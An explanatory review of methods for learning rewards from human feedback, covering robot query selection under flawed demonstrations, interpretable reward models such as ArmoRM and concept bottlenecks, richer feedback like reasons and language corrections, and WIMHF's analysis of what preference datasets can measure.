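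The query shows two paths that are equally far from the laptop, but path A passes one unit farther from the person. If the weight is +0.8, the scaled difference is 2.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the user picks A with probability 0.88. If the weight is −0.8, the probability is 0.12. Either way, a robot that knew the weight would still have 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

A robot that represents its own uncertainty gives each sign a probability of 50%. Its average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so the expected information gain is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits.

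Poor demonstrations have made the other robot 95% sure that the weight is −0.8. Its average prediction for A is 0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.12 = 0.16, which has an entropy of 0.63 bits. The expected gain is only 0.63 − 0.53 = 0.10 bits. The robot will first ask any other question with a higher expected gain, including a pointless one about the apple.

Now suppose that the user actually wants the cup kept away and picks A each time. Every such answer multiplies the odds in favour of +0.8 by about 7.4:

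| Answers in favour of A | Ignorant robot's confidence in +0.8 | Misled robot's confidence in +0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 88% | 28% |
| 2 | 98% | 74% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 95% |

The misled robot recovers. After one surprising answer, it values the next question of this kind at 0.39 bits, so it will probably ask again soon. Most of the harm from being misled comes from the delay before the first question, which suggests that editing the belief should help most when the robot can ask only a few questions.

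Editing the belief can also do harm. If the user wanted the cup close, the misled robot was right, and flattening its belief would discard evidence worth about one and a half answers. This happened in some of the simulations, where the program wrongly classed height above the table as underspecified. The robot then started behind one that had the correct list and stayed behind until the answers replaced the lost information. Merker and colleagues leave updating the list during questioning to future work.

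### Telling people what to attend to

The robot can also use the list before a query, to tell the user that it is uncertain about the distance to the person and ask them to focus on that when comparing the paths. The program then sets the attention to every other feature to zero when it interprets the answer. Comparing two paths that pass at the same distance from the person would therefore provide no information, however much they differed otherwise.

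This makes the answers easier to interpret if people follow the instruction, but it can mislead the robot if they don't. Suppose path A keeps the cup farther from the user but passes over the laptop, and the user picks path B to protect the laptop. The program ignores the laptop in this comparison, so it treats the choice as evidence that the user wants the cup close to them.

### The simulations

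Merker and colleagues tested the edited belief in the coffee scene and in a kitchen scene, where the arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. Each scene had four features that mattered and four that didn't. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the features that mattered. Each scene therefore had four configurations with one neglected feature and six with two, for a total of 20 across both scenes. After each query, the researchers took the 20 test paths with the highest learned reward and calculated their true reward.

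Across the 20 configurations, the edited belief scored an average of 13.0% higher than the standard method after 5 queries and 11.3% higher after 10. The largest gap was 30.8%, after 4 queries in the kitchen scene, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The abstract leads with this largest gap, but the averages are a better guide to what a user could expect.

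This is close to a fair comparison with information gain, since both methods received the same number of answers. The researchers also tested possible causes of the improvement separately. Replacing the original belief with a Gaussian made the results slightly worse, so the Gaussian itself didn't cause the improvement. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped, but less than the full edit. A version that chose the questions most informative about the neglected features but kept the misleading belief also learned more slowly than the full method, because the robot started out confident in the wrong answer.

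In simulation, explanations made little difference to the edited belief when the teacher had neglected two features. When the teacher had neglected one, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. It declined because the squares of the robot's weights can add up to at most 1. In the example above, the true weights are 0.8 for the person and 0.6 for the laptop, whose squares add up to exactly 1. If a long run of questions about personal space pushes the person's weight up to 0.95, the laptop's weight can be no more than 0.31. The robot would then treat the person as three times as important as the laptop, when the true ratio is 4 to 3. The user's answers would not correct this, because the user has been told to ignore the laptop.

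A sensible robot would widen the instruction once it had learned the sign and rough size of the neglected weight. Merker and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it, and they point out that changing the instructions partway through might confuse people.

### The user study

Twelve people then answered queries about the coffee scene in a two-by-two design. The robot started with either the standard belief or the edited one, and it either explained what to focus on or didn't. Each participant went through all four combinations. In each, they answered ten queries after a lesson that neglected the laptop and ten after one that neglected the person.

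After ten queries, the edited belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both). Used separately, they helped by similar amounts. Used together, they helped more than their separate effects would predict (interaction p = 0.002).

When queries came with an explanation, participants found them easier to answer and understood their purpose better, but didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn. The table shows how demanding participants found each version, scored from 0 to 100 on a standard questionnaire, and how they ranked the four.

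| Version | Workload | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard belief | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Edited belief | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard belief with explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Edited belief with explanation | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The differences in rank weren't statistically significant. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and another liked doing the balancing themselves. Their comments fit the simulations, in which answers about a single feature taught the robot nothing about the trade-offs.

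In simulation, adding explanations to the standard belief eventually made the results worse, but in the study with real people it made them better after ten queries. A likely reason is that the simulated user already weighs every feature perfectly, so telling it to ignore some of them can only remove information. Real people can't attend to everything at once, so the same instruction may remove more confusion than information. The study also stopped at ten queries, perhaps before any decline would have appeared.

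The study tested the robot's questions and explanations but not its diagnosis of what the teacher had neglected, because the robot received the true list of well-taught, underspecified and irrelevant features. A simulated teacher, rather than the participants, gave the flawed demonstrations. Every participant started from the same demonstrations, so the size of the improvement may depend on how misleading those were. The researchers also told participants what to want (an upright mug, close to the table and away from the laptop and the person) and scored the results against a reward set in advance, so the study measured how well people could convey someone else's preferences.

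In the earlier paper, most of the benefit of explanations came from how the program interpreted people's behaviour. The October study changed both the instructions and the interpretation without including the comparison that would separate their effects, so it also leaves open how much each contributed.

To check whether preference queries are less work, the researchers compared the workload of people in their explanation conditions with that of people who had moved the real arm by hand. Those answering queries reported much lower physical demand (3.8 compared with 31.7), but their overall workload was not significantly lower (17.4 compared with 24.2). The two groups were made up of different people, and those answering queries only had to click on animations.

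### A knife, a stove and a cat

The researchers also tested the learned rewards on a real arm that carried a knife across a kitchen counter. The arm had to stay away from a stove and a cat and avoid pointing the blade at the cat. They did all the learning beforehand in simulation and ran only the best paths on the arm. With the edited belief, the arm kept clear of the cat and the stove whichever feature the teacher had neglected. With the standard belief, it carried the knife noticeably closer to the cat when the teacher had neglected the cat, and closer to the stove when the teacher had neglected that.

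When the teacher had neglected the direction of the blade, all the methods, including asking random questions, produced similar paths. Diagnosing what the teacher neglected adds little in a case like this, because the available paths varied so widely in where the knife pointed that a question about almost any pair was informative about it.

The method had a different weakness with the stove. The feature measured the distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still score well. Asking more questions about that feature would not fix this, because the method can find a neglected feature on its list but cannot detect that the list needs a better one.

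The reward in this approach is a weighted sum of at most eight named features, and the readout consists of the variation in the demonstrations and a belief about those weights. The only neural network involved is the language model that votes on relevance, and nobody inspects it. The named features make this a favourable case for inspection. A chat assistant's neural reward model has no weight called "politeness" to flatten, so someone would first have to build a list of named properties, for instance by paying people to label them, or find equivalent features inside the network.

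### Other ways to show people what a system is learning

A system can show people the whole range of its behaviour and let them choose what to compare, instead of describing its uncertainty in words. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a dashboard that arranges clips of a simulated robot in a ring, with similar movements grouped together. Users can compare two whole groups at once. Coloured lines connect clips they have already compared, and grey lines mark suggested pairs on which three copies of the reward model disagree.

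The dashboard keeps all the clips in view, which makes it easier to notice missing comparisons. If users only say that standing is better than lying on the ground, a robot that should learn to walk may learn to stand still, so somebody also has to include less obvious comparisons, such as crawling and lying still. But the dashboard doesn't show the rewards that the model predicts, because Kompatscher and colleagues didn't want them to influence people's judgement. Merker's explanations similarly name the uncertain feature without revealing the robot's current estimate of its weight.

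The main result, a 69.34% improvement over ordinary pairwise comparison, comes from simulated users who chose their groups by looking up the true rewards. They also gave more preferences, about 690 on average compared with 400. When the researchers held the number of preferences equal, the simulated dashboard users still did better, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

In a user study, ten experts in reinforcement learning gave feedback for 21 minutes with each interface. They gave 86.7% more preferences with the dashboard and made slightly fewer errors (10.8% compared with 12.8%). The resulting policies earned 60.9% more reward on average, although Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance for this with so few people. Participants found the dashboard harder to use. It also works best with fewer than 200 clips at a time, so it would not suit the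 enormous range of replies a language model can write.

Another approach is to make the policy readable and ask people about its properties. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses policies that are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of simple tests. Its program, PASTEL, describes each tree by four attributes: the reward it earns, its depth, its number of leaves, and whether it uses a particular input or action. The user chooses between two trees, and PASTEL learns a weight for each attribute and breeds new trees that fit those weights better. The user can read the weights and check whether they are right. These preferences concern the policy as a whole, so a user could choose a tree that drives slightly worse but is short enough to audit.

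PASTEL asked 20 questions in a pole-balancing task and 40 in a simple driving task. Its final trees scored 0.99 and 0.98, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they fit the user's preferences. But all the users were simulated, and their preferences depended only on the four attributes PASTEL already knew about. As with the stove, the experiment could not reveal a missing attribute. Milani and colleagues also warn that people may trust a system just because it is labeled "interpretable", without using the tools for checking it.

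They tested how much each part of the program contributed. Without new trees, the scores fell to 0.89 for pole-balancing and 0.94 for driving. Choosing questions at random instead of by their method changed both scores by less than 0.01, perhaps because four weights are easy to learn from almost any set of questions.

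## Asking people for reasons as well as choices

A reward model for text can also have readable weights if its designers build it around named properties of a reply, such as helpfulness or politeness, which researchers call concepts. These concepts play the same role as the robot's task features, but no sensor can measure helpfulness the way it measures the distance to a laptop. The model has to learn each concept from labelled examples, so its designers have to collect those examples as well as people's choices between two replies.

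### ArmoRM, a reward with 19 parts

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, an early model of this kind. In the paper's example, 40% of a reply's score comes from its helpfulness and 60% from its length. Anyone who could see that split would know that the model overrates long replies, and could change the weights.

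ArmoRM starts from an 8-billion-parameter language model already trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model. Wang and colleagues froze it and added a layer that predicts 19 kinds of ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, drawn from eight datasets. Ratings record how much better one reply is than another, which comparisons leave out. For example, two replies rated 1 and 5 produce the same comparison as two rated 2 and 3.

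A small second network, the gate, takes the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the ratings. Safety can therefore count heavily for prompts that could lead to dangerous answers and hardly at all for requests for help with maths.

Most of the ratings rose with the length of the reply, and a mixture with no negative weights would have kept this bias. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted rating had zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The correction holds on average over that dataset, so longer replies could still get higher ratings on particular kinds of prompt.

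RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two replies. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on it, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it started from and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. It gained most on reasoning (97.3 compared with 86.4) and difficult chat (76.8 compared with 65.1), and lost a little on ordinary chat. Named parts evidently don't have to make a reward model less accurate. But ArmoRM also received extra training on ratings and comparisons, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the named parts. Also, only the last step is readable. Everything below it is an ordinary neural network, and interpreting that requires other tools, such as the library that *reward-lens* (2026) introduces.

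### The Concept Bottleneck Reward Model

In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) objected that some of ArmoRM's 19 ratings repeat each other, that the datasets cover the ratings unevenly, and that nobody had tested whether the predicted ratings were right. They also objected that ArmoRM assumes all the concept labels are available, although labels are the expensive part.

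Laguna and colleagues' model is based on the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts from the input, then calculates its output from those concepts alone. Laguna's version scores each reply on ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. As in ArmoRM, a second component uses the prompt to set a weight for each concept, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. Each score is a bell-shaped distribution, and its variance represents the model's uncertainty. To compare two replies on a concept, the program subtracts one mean from the other and adds the variances.

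Take a simplified version with three concepts and invented numbers. Somebody asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the model compares two replies:

| Concept | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Contribution to A's lead | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | +1.2 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Verbosity | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.9 |

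Reply A scores 1.9 and reply B scores 1.5. Using the mean scores, this lead of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.60 that people prefer A. The table shows that A leads only because of correctness. If an engineer checks the replies and finds them equally correct, she can set that contribution to zero, and the probability drops to 0.31.

### Which label to buy

In this system, a concept label records which of two replies is better on one concept, such as readability. Each pair of replies has ten possible labels. The program chooses a batch of labels to collect, retrains the model on them, and repeats. Laguna and colleagues compared four rules for choosing each batch.

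The simplest picks at random. The second picks the label with the highest variance. The third, influence plus uncertainty, fixes a concept at a set value, measures how much the difference in reward changes, and adds a tenth of the variance. The fourth uses expected information gain, which requires several plausible versions of the model. Suppose there are two, equally credible. Both give reply A a 69% chance of being the more correct one. On verbosity, they give A 74% and 64%. On helpfulness they disagree sharply, with 70% and 10%. The last three rules then value the three labels as follows:

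| Rule | Correctness | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Label it picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Verbosity |
| Influence plus uncertainty | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.49 | Correctness |
| Information gain (bits) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.01 | Helpfulness |

The paper gives the two terms of the information-gain formula in the wrong order, as average of H(p) − H(average of p) instead of H(average of p) − average of H(p). The average of several entropies can never exceed the entropy of the average, so the printed version is always zero or negative. In the example, it gives −0.30 for helpfulness and 0 for correctness, so a program that maximised it would choose the correctness label, which provides no information. The mistake is probably only in the paper, since a program with the terms reversed would be unlikely to produce the good results that Laguna and colleagues report.

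### A more legible model, not a more accurate one

They tested the rules on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 64,000 prompts and four replies to each, drawn from a pool of 17 language models. Over five runs with different random seeds, choosing labels by information gain raised concept accuracy (the share of concept labels that the model predicts correctly) fastest. Influence plus uncertainty came second. Choosing by variance made no significant difference, likely because high variance can mean that two replies are hard to tell apart on some concept, and collecting the label doesn't make them easier to tell apart.

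Better-chosen labels made the model's description of the replies more accurate, but its accuracy at predicting which reply wins stayed about the same under all four rules. This helps an engineer who wants to interpret the model, but it gives no reason to expect better choices from it.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, not people, judged which reply was better on each of the ten concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Laguna and colleagues then calculated the preference labels as a linear combination of those scores, so the concepts were bound to account for the preferences. The experiment shows that a program can learn reasons efficiently when all of them are on its list, but it can't show whether people's reasons are all on that list.

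The benefit also depended on the language model that turned the text into numbers. Laguna and colleagues used LLaMA-2 7B, which came out before UltraFeedback. When they switched to the newer Llama-3 8B, collecting concept labels brought little or no improvement. They suspect that Llama 3's training data included UltraFeedback, so its representations already contained the answers. A newer model might also simply represent helpfulness and readability better. Either way, concept labels may help less with current models than the main result suggests.

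### Are the named concepts the real reasons?

In a bottleneck, information reaches the reward only through the named concepts, but the resulting explanation can still be misleading in two ways. The list of concepts may leave out something people care about, such as humour. Some methods discover concepts from the comparisons instead of fixing them in advance, but somebody still has to name them. A score may also carry more information than the concept's name suggests, which researchers call leakage.

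The two problems are connected. Suppose people like friendly replies, but friendliness isn't on the list of concepts. Training rewards the model for predicting choices, which pushes it to include friendliness in the scores for the listed concepts. The readability labels only record which of two replies is more readable, so the model can match every label and still widen the gap between their readability scores when the more readable reply is also friendlier. An engineer would then see perfect concept accuracy and a large contribution from "readability", and would draw the wrong conclusion about what people value.

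*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage in classifiers, using artificial data whose concepts are unrelated to the correct answer. A model that passed on graded concept scores was still highly accurate, so the scores must have carried other information. When the model could pass on only a yes or no for each concept, accuracy fell to nearly 0.5, as it should have. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives another example, in which a model raises its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Such leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly hurt performance.

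Researchers have responded by trying to measure it. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

leakage = H(answer, given the true concepts) − H(answer, given the true concepts and the predicted scores)

If the true concepts are known, the predicted concept scores should give no further information about the answer, and any they do give is leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) adds a measure of how much information the concept scores contain about one another, and compares pairs of models with similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage. Accuracy on concepts and answers is therefore not enough to show that a bottleneck is free of leakage.

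A low leakage score isn't enough either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares several designs on images. Leakage from concepts to answers was 0.108 for a probabilistic bottleneck and 0.052 for a standard one. The probabilistic design, like Laguna's, predicts a distribution for each concept. A third design scored 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. These figures come from a single run, and image classifiers may not behave like reward models. Laguna and her co-author Vogt also worked on a leakage measure of their own, in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), but the reward-model paper only warns about leakage and reports no measurement.

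Passing on only a yes or no for each concept would limit leakage, but a reward model would then treat a slightly more helpful reply like a much more helpful one. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also notes that forcing a predictor to use only the bottleneck can make it substantially worse at its task. So when the list of concepts is incomplete, preventing leakage may reduce accuracy, while allowing it makes the named scores misleading. One compromise is a bypass, a path from the input to the output that goes around the concepts, though the paper treats this as a form of leakage too. In a reward model, giving the bypass its own term in the sum would at least let an engineer see how much of the reward the named concepts fail to explain.

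### Asking which properties mattered

Even a perfect concept label describes only the reply, not why a person chose it. In the polite-or-helpful problem, the more polite reply is always the more helpful one too, so labeling both concepts leaves the weights on politeness and helpfulness as uncertain as before. Separating those weights without new pairs requires asking people what their choices depended on.

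Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked users for reasons as well as choices, using pictures of mushrooms that vary in six features, such as colour, shape and smell. Their system asks which of two mushrooms the user prefers, then which colour, which shape and so on. It also asks the user to describe the features that mattered. The system assumes that any feature the user didn't mention was irrelevant to that choice, so it creates new comparisons by swapping the values of those features between the two mushrooms and keeping the user's answer. If the user names one feature and the mushrooms differ in the other five, a single answer yields 31 extra comparisons.

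For the chat assistant, this would supply the missing comparison. A user who says "I picked it because it solved my problem" implies that a curt solution would also beat a charming reply that didn't solve the problem. Peng and colleagues caution that such swaps may be hard to make in text. Changing one number in a description of a mushroom is easy, but removing only the politeness from a reply would require somebody to rewrite it.

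In simulations, the full method learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than a method that used choices alone, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task, where real people described their preferences in their own words ("american or delta prefered") and GPT-4 identified which of eight features they meant.

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question, and gave them 30 questions each. The answers again produced better rewards than choices alone. People who judged every feature separately found it harder to describe their preferences, were more frustrated and took longer than people who only chose between mushrooms. Those who also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in difficulty, frustration or time. This is odd because, by the paper's account, they answered the same feature questions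 in addition to writing. With only 12 people in each group, the result may be due to chance.

The researchers taught participants to read a reward function and calculate how tasty each mushroom was, so the participants knew exactly which features counted and weren't giving reasons of their own. Someone judging a chat assistant may leave out a reason because it is obvious, or because they never noticed it. Merker and colleagues designed their robot on the assumption that a teacher may neglect something important, whereas Peng's program assumes that a feature the person doesn't mention didn't affect the choice. Peng and colleagues limit the resulting errors by swapping only the values in the pair at hand, and don't assume that an unmentioned feature never matters. They also acknowledge that some preferences don't split into features. A person may prefer footballs to basketballs without caring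 about size, colour or bounce.

### Telling a robot what to change

*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the choice with a correction in words. The robot shows one movement, and the user says how it should differ, for example "move farther from the stove".

The program interprets such a comment with two neural networks, which turn movements and sentences into points in the same space. Hirota and colleagues trained them on pairs of movements, each with a sentence describing the difference, so that the step from one movement to the other has the same direction as the sentence. Adding the point for the user's sentence to the point for the movement on the screen gives an imaginary, improved movement. The program fits a Bradley-Terry model in which the improved movement beats the original.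 It also assumes that the user mentioned the most important problem, so the improved movement should beat those that other comments would have produced. In simulation, learning from both kinds of comparison worked better than learning from either alone.

A comment can carry more information than a choice. In the kitchen used for the user studies, a robot arm had to fetch a spoon while avoiding a pan, and the training sentences concerned three features: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan, and how well it picked up the spoon. If a person can ask for more or less of any one feature, their comment is one of six options and carries up to 2.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two movements.

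Ten people taught a real robot arm both ways, with 20 answers each. They rated the experience 23.9% higher on average when giving comments. Comments also took 11.3% less time than comparisons, even with typing, because people had to watch only one movement. However, eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, while only six said the same of comments. Participants also rated the movement that scored highest under each learned reward, and the rewards learned from comments did significantly better over the session. Because participants judged by their own standards, these ratings are better evidence about real preferences than the mushroom study's results.

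Hirota and colleagues also let the robot choose which movement to show, using information gain with the terms in the right order. In a further study with ten people, this raised survey ratings by 8.31% over random choice, but its advantage in learning wasn't statistically significant. The robot showed 20 of only 32 possible movements, so the two methods must often have shown the same ones.

The system can interpret only comments about the objects and differences in its training data. Hirota and colleagues give "Be careful around that stove" as an example of a comment they can't yet handle, because it doesn't specify what should change. A missing feature is therefore still a problem, although a person reading the comments could spot it.

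### Saying that a choice was about safety

A simpler approach is to let people mark some choices as more serious than others. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues did this for a car in a racing game. The user watches two clips from a learned simulator and says whether the car stays off the grass in each. If it does in only one, the program automatically marks that clip as preferred. If both are safe, the user picks the better one.

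Normally, the training target for a chosen clip is a probability of 1. Here it is 1 only if the other clip was unsafe, and 0.75 if the user simply liked one better. The model meets a target of 0.75 once it scores the chosen clip 1.1 points higher, but no lead is large enough to reach a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the scores of safe and unsafe clips apart. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that the resulting reward puts safety first, but their argument shows only that, when the model is undecided, an answer about safety pushes the two scores apart twice as strongly as an ordinary one. This makes safer driving likely but doesn't guarantee it.

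Stating the reason took little extra time, 7.9 seconds per question compared with 7.4 for preferences that also allowed ties. After 500 questions, the car drove on the grass significantly less than with plain preferences (p = 0.02) and slowed down for bends. It also earned significantly less reward in the game than the version without reasons (p = 0.006). Both tests compare ten drives by models trained on one person's answers, so they are weak evidence of how the method would work for other people.

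A second person labeled the same 600 pairs. Excluding pairs that either person skipped, the two disagreed on about 2% of pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of pairs where both clips were safe. This supports giving the safety answers more weight, but the extra weight also makes mistakes in them more harmful. The car still drove well after the researchers corrupted 60% of the ordinary answers, but when they corrupted the safety answers instead, the method failed once more than 15% were wrong.

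In this system, the user supplies the reason, but the engineer decides how much it counts, and the effects of that decision are hard to predict. In a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, Kazantzidis and colleagues lowered the target for avoiding cars from 1 to 0.98 and left the other targets at 1. The car had more collisions, as they expected. It also hit slightly more potholes, because the collisions knocked it into the potholes.

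## Finding out what a set of human comparisons can teach

A concept bottleneck can only use properties that somebody has already listed. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents WIMHF, a method that extracts the list of properties from pairs of replies that people have compared. WIMHF inspects the preference data rather than a reward model, so an engineer can use it before training anything.

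### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues call a property a measurable preference if the two replies differ on it in some pairs. It is an expressed preference if it also predicts which reply people chose. Measurable preferences depend only on the replies, so an engineer can check them before paying for labels. In the paper's example, if both replies are secular or both are traditional in every pair, the labels can't be used to learn which values people prefer.

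Suppose a company collects 10,000 pairs of replies to questions about medicines, and the two replies in each pair are equally honest. Let z be how much more honest reply A is than reply B, and let β be how much the annotators care about honesty. In the Bradley-Terry model, honesty adds β × z to the difference in reward between the replies.

Since z is 0 in every pair, β × z is also 0, whatever β is. An annotator who cares deeply about honesty will give the same answers as one who doesn't care at all. More labels on these pairs or more careful annotators would provide no information about β. The company needs new pairs, such as one where the assistant admits in one reply that it doesn't know the right dose and invents a dose in the other, with the same confident, friendly tone in both. Without such pairs, the reward model will still score dishonest replies, but the annotators' choices won't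 have determined how honesty affects the score.

In the polite-or-helpful problem, both properties varied but always together, so people's reasons could have helped to separate them. Annotators' reasons can't mention a difference in honesty here, because the options they compare don't differ in honesty.

### From pairs of replies to named features

WIMHF first uses a text embedding model from OpenAI to turn each reply into 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. WIMHF then subtracts reply B's numbers from reply A's. If the prompt is "Is a hot dog a sandwich?", one reply might say yes and the other that it depends on the reader's beliefs. Both are about hot dogs, so the subtraction removes much of what they share and leaves the contrast between a firm answer and a hedged one.

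A sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if reply A shows more of the property, negative if reply B does, and zero if they do not differ. Autoencoders for a language model's activations often need tens of thousands of features, but replies in a pair differ in far fewer ways. When Movva and colleagues tried 128 features on one dataset, they got 72 distinct ones instead of 24. But across the datasets, larger autoencoders had more redundant features and did not predict choices any better.

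To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs for which the feature has high values and describes what distinguishes the replies, for example "uses emojis". It repeats this with different samples to produce five descriptions. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs in which the feature is active and judges which reply fits each description better. The correlation between its judgements and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. WIMHF keeps the description with the highest fidelity, and drops the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant.

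On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with 4.9 when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data. The threshold is fairly low, though. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 tests, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the mean fidelity was 0.33. Movva and colleagues treat the names as starting points and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values before acting on a name.

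The last step uses logistic regression to predict people's choices from each feature in turn. It controls for the difference in length between replies because people often prefer longer ones. The result for each feature is a change in win rate, such as an increase of 19 percentage points for replies with Markdown formatting.

### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets. LMArena contains votes by users of a public site that compares chatbots, and the Reddit dataset compares comments by their upvotes. HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment and PKU-SafeRLHF contain judgements that researchers collected about chatbot replies, and Tulu 3 is a mixture of preference data. Movva and colleagues removed questions that have objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions.

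For five of the datasets, they compared the features' predictions with those of a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives each method's AUC, which is the probability that the method ranks a random pair that A won above a random pair that B won. Guessing scores 0.5. The last column is the features' improvement over guessing divided by the reward model's.

| Dataset | Reward model | Embeddings | Sparse features | Share of reward model's gain |
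|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, or 84% when measured against the embeddings. On HH-RLHF, most of the loss occurs before the autoencoder is applied, because the embeddings predict much worse than the reward model. One reason may be that WIMHF embeds only the replies, so the embeddings don't capture whether a reply suits its prompt. Adding terms that combine the prompt with the reply raised the embeddings' score on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

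Some Community Alignment annotators had written down why they chose a reply. WIMHF never used these explanations, but a language model judged that 60.4% of them matched at least one of the four most active features. For four random inactive features, the rate was 33.3%. Many of the descriptions are therefore broad enough to match by chance. Three machine learning researchers from outside the project rated the 47 most predictive features and found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer.

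These checks cover only features that WIMHF found, so they give less assurance about a property missing from its list. Movva and colleagues excluded maths and coding partly because text embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct. Replies that give the right and wrong doses of a medicine may have almost the same embedding, so WIMHF could miss a difference in honesty that the pairs do contain. With only 32 features, it could also miss a rare difference. A company that cares about honesty should therefore have people check a sample of pairs directly for differences in honesty.

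WIMHF would not solve the polite-or-helpful problem either, because nothing makes the autoencoder separate the two properties, and GPT-5 may name the combined feature after either one. Movva and colleagues say that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them.

### What the datasets can measure, and where they conflict

The way researchers generate replies largely determines which preferences they can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment both told annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM took its replies from 21 language models, and the replies differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment asked one model for four replies with "diverse values". Those replies are similar in style but differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. An engineer who wants to learn about people's values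 could find out how the replies differ before collecting any labels.

Preferences sometimes conflict across datasets. On LMArena, replies that refuse a request win 31 percentage points less often. But on HH-RLHF, replies that go along with violent or illegal requests win 14 points less often, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, replies that fulfil a harmful request win 34 points less often. To compare the same properties across datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model label 10,000 random pairs from each. Flippant jokes helped a reply on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM annotators disliked it more than any other property in the comparison. Developers often mix such datasets, and the conflicting preferences may then cancel out or affect the model unpredictably.

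A reward model can also learn the wrong lesson from a clear preference. On Community Alignment, replies that emphasise environmental sustainability win 34 points less often, even though 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. People probably rejected these replies because sustainability had nothing to do with their question. For example, when somebody asks for an elegant outfit for a formal event, one reply recommends renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the planet. A reward model could learn to penalise the topic everywhere, including in answers about climate policy. Movva and colleagues suggest sampling replies that guard against this, which could mean using prompts where sustainability is relevant.

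### Overruling the voters

On LMArena, the refusal feature had its strongest values in pairs where one reply declined a harmful request and the other often fulfilled it. Users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe reply. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs, trained a reward model on the result, and tested it on RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25% on safety. The safety score rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 swaps. Scores for other abilities, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

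The paper's "+37%" is therefore a gain of 37 percentage points, and the model still fails most of the safety test. Movva and colleagues relabelled the pairs but did not test removing them, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the new labels and how much from losing the old ones. They also trained only a reward model, so nobody knows how a chatbot trained on it would behave. And they didn't compare WIMHF with asking a language model to find refusals of harmful requests. That would probably work too, but engineers would first have to suspect that refusals are the problem, and WIMHF can give them a reason to.

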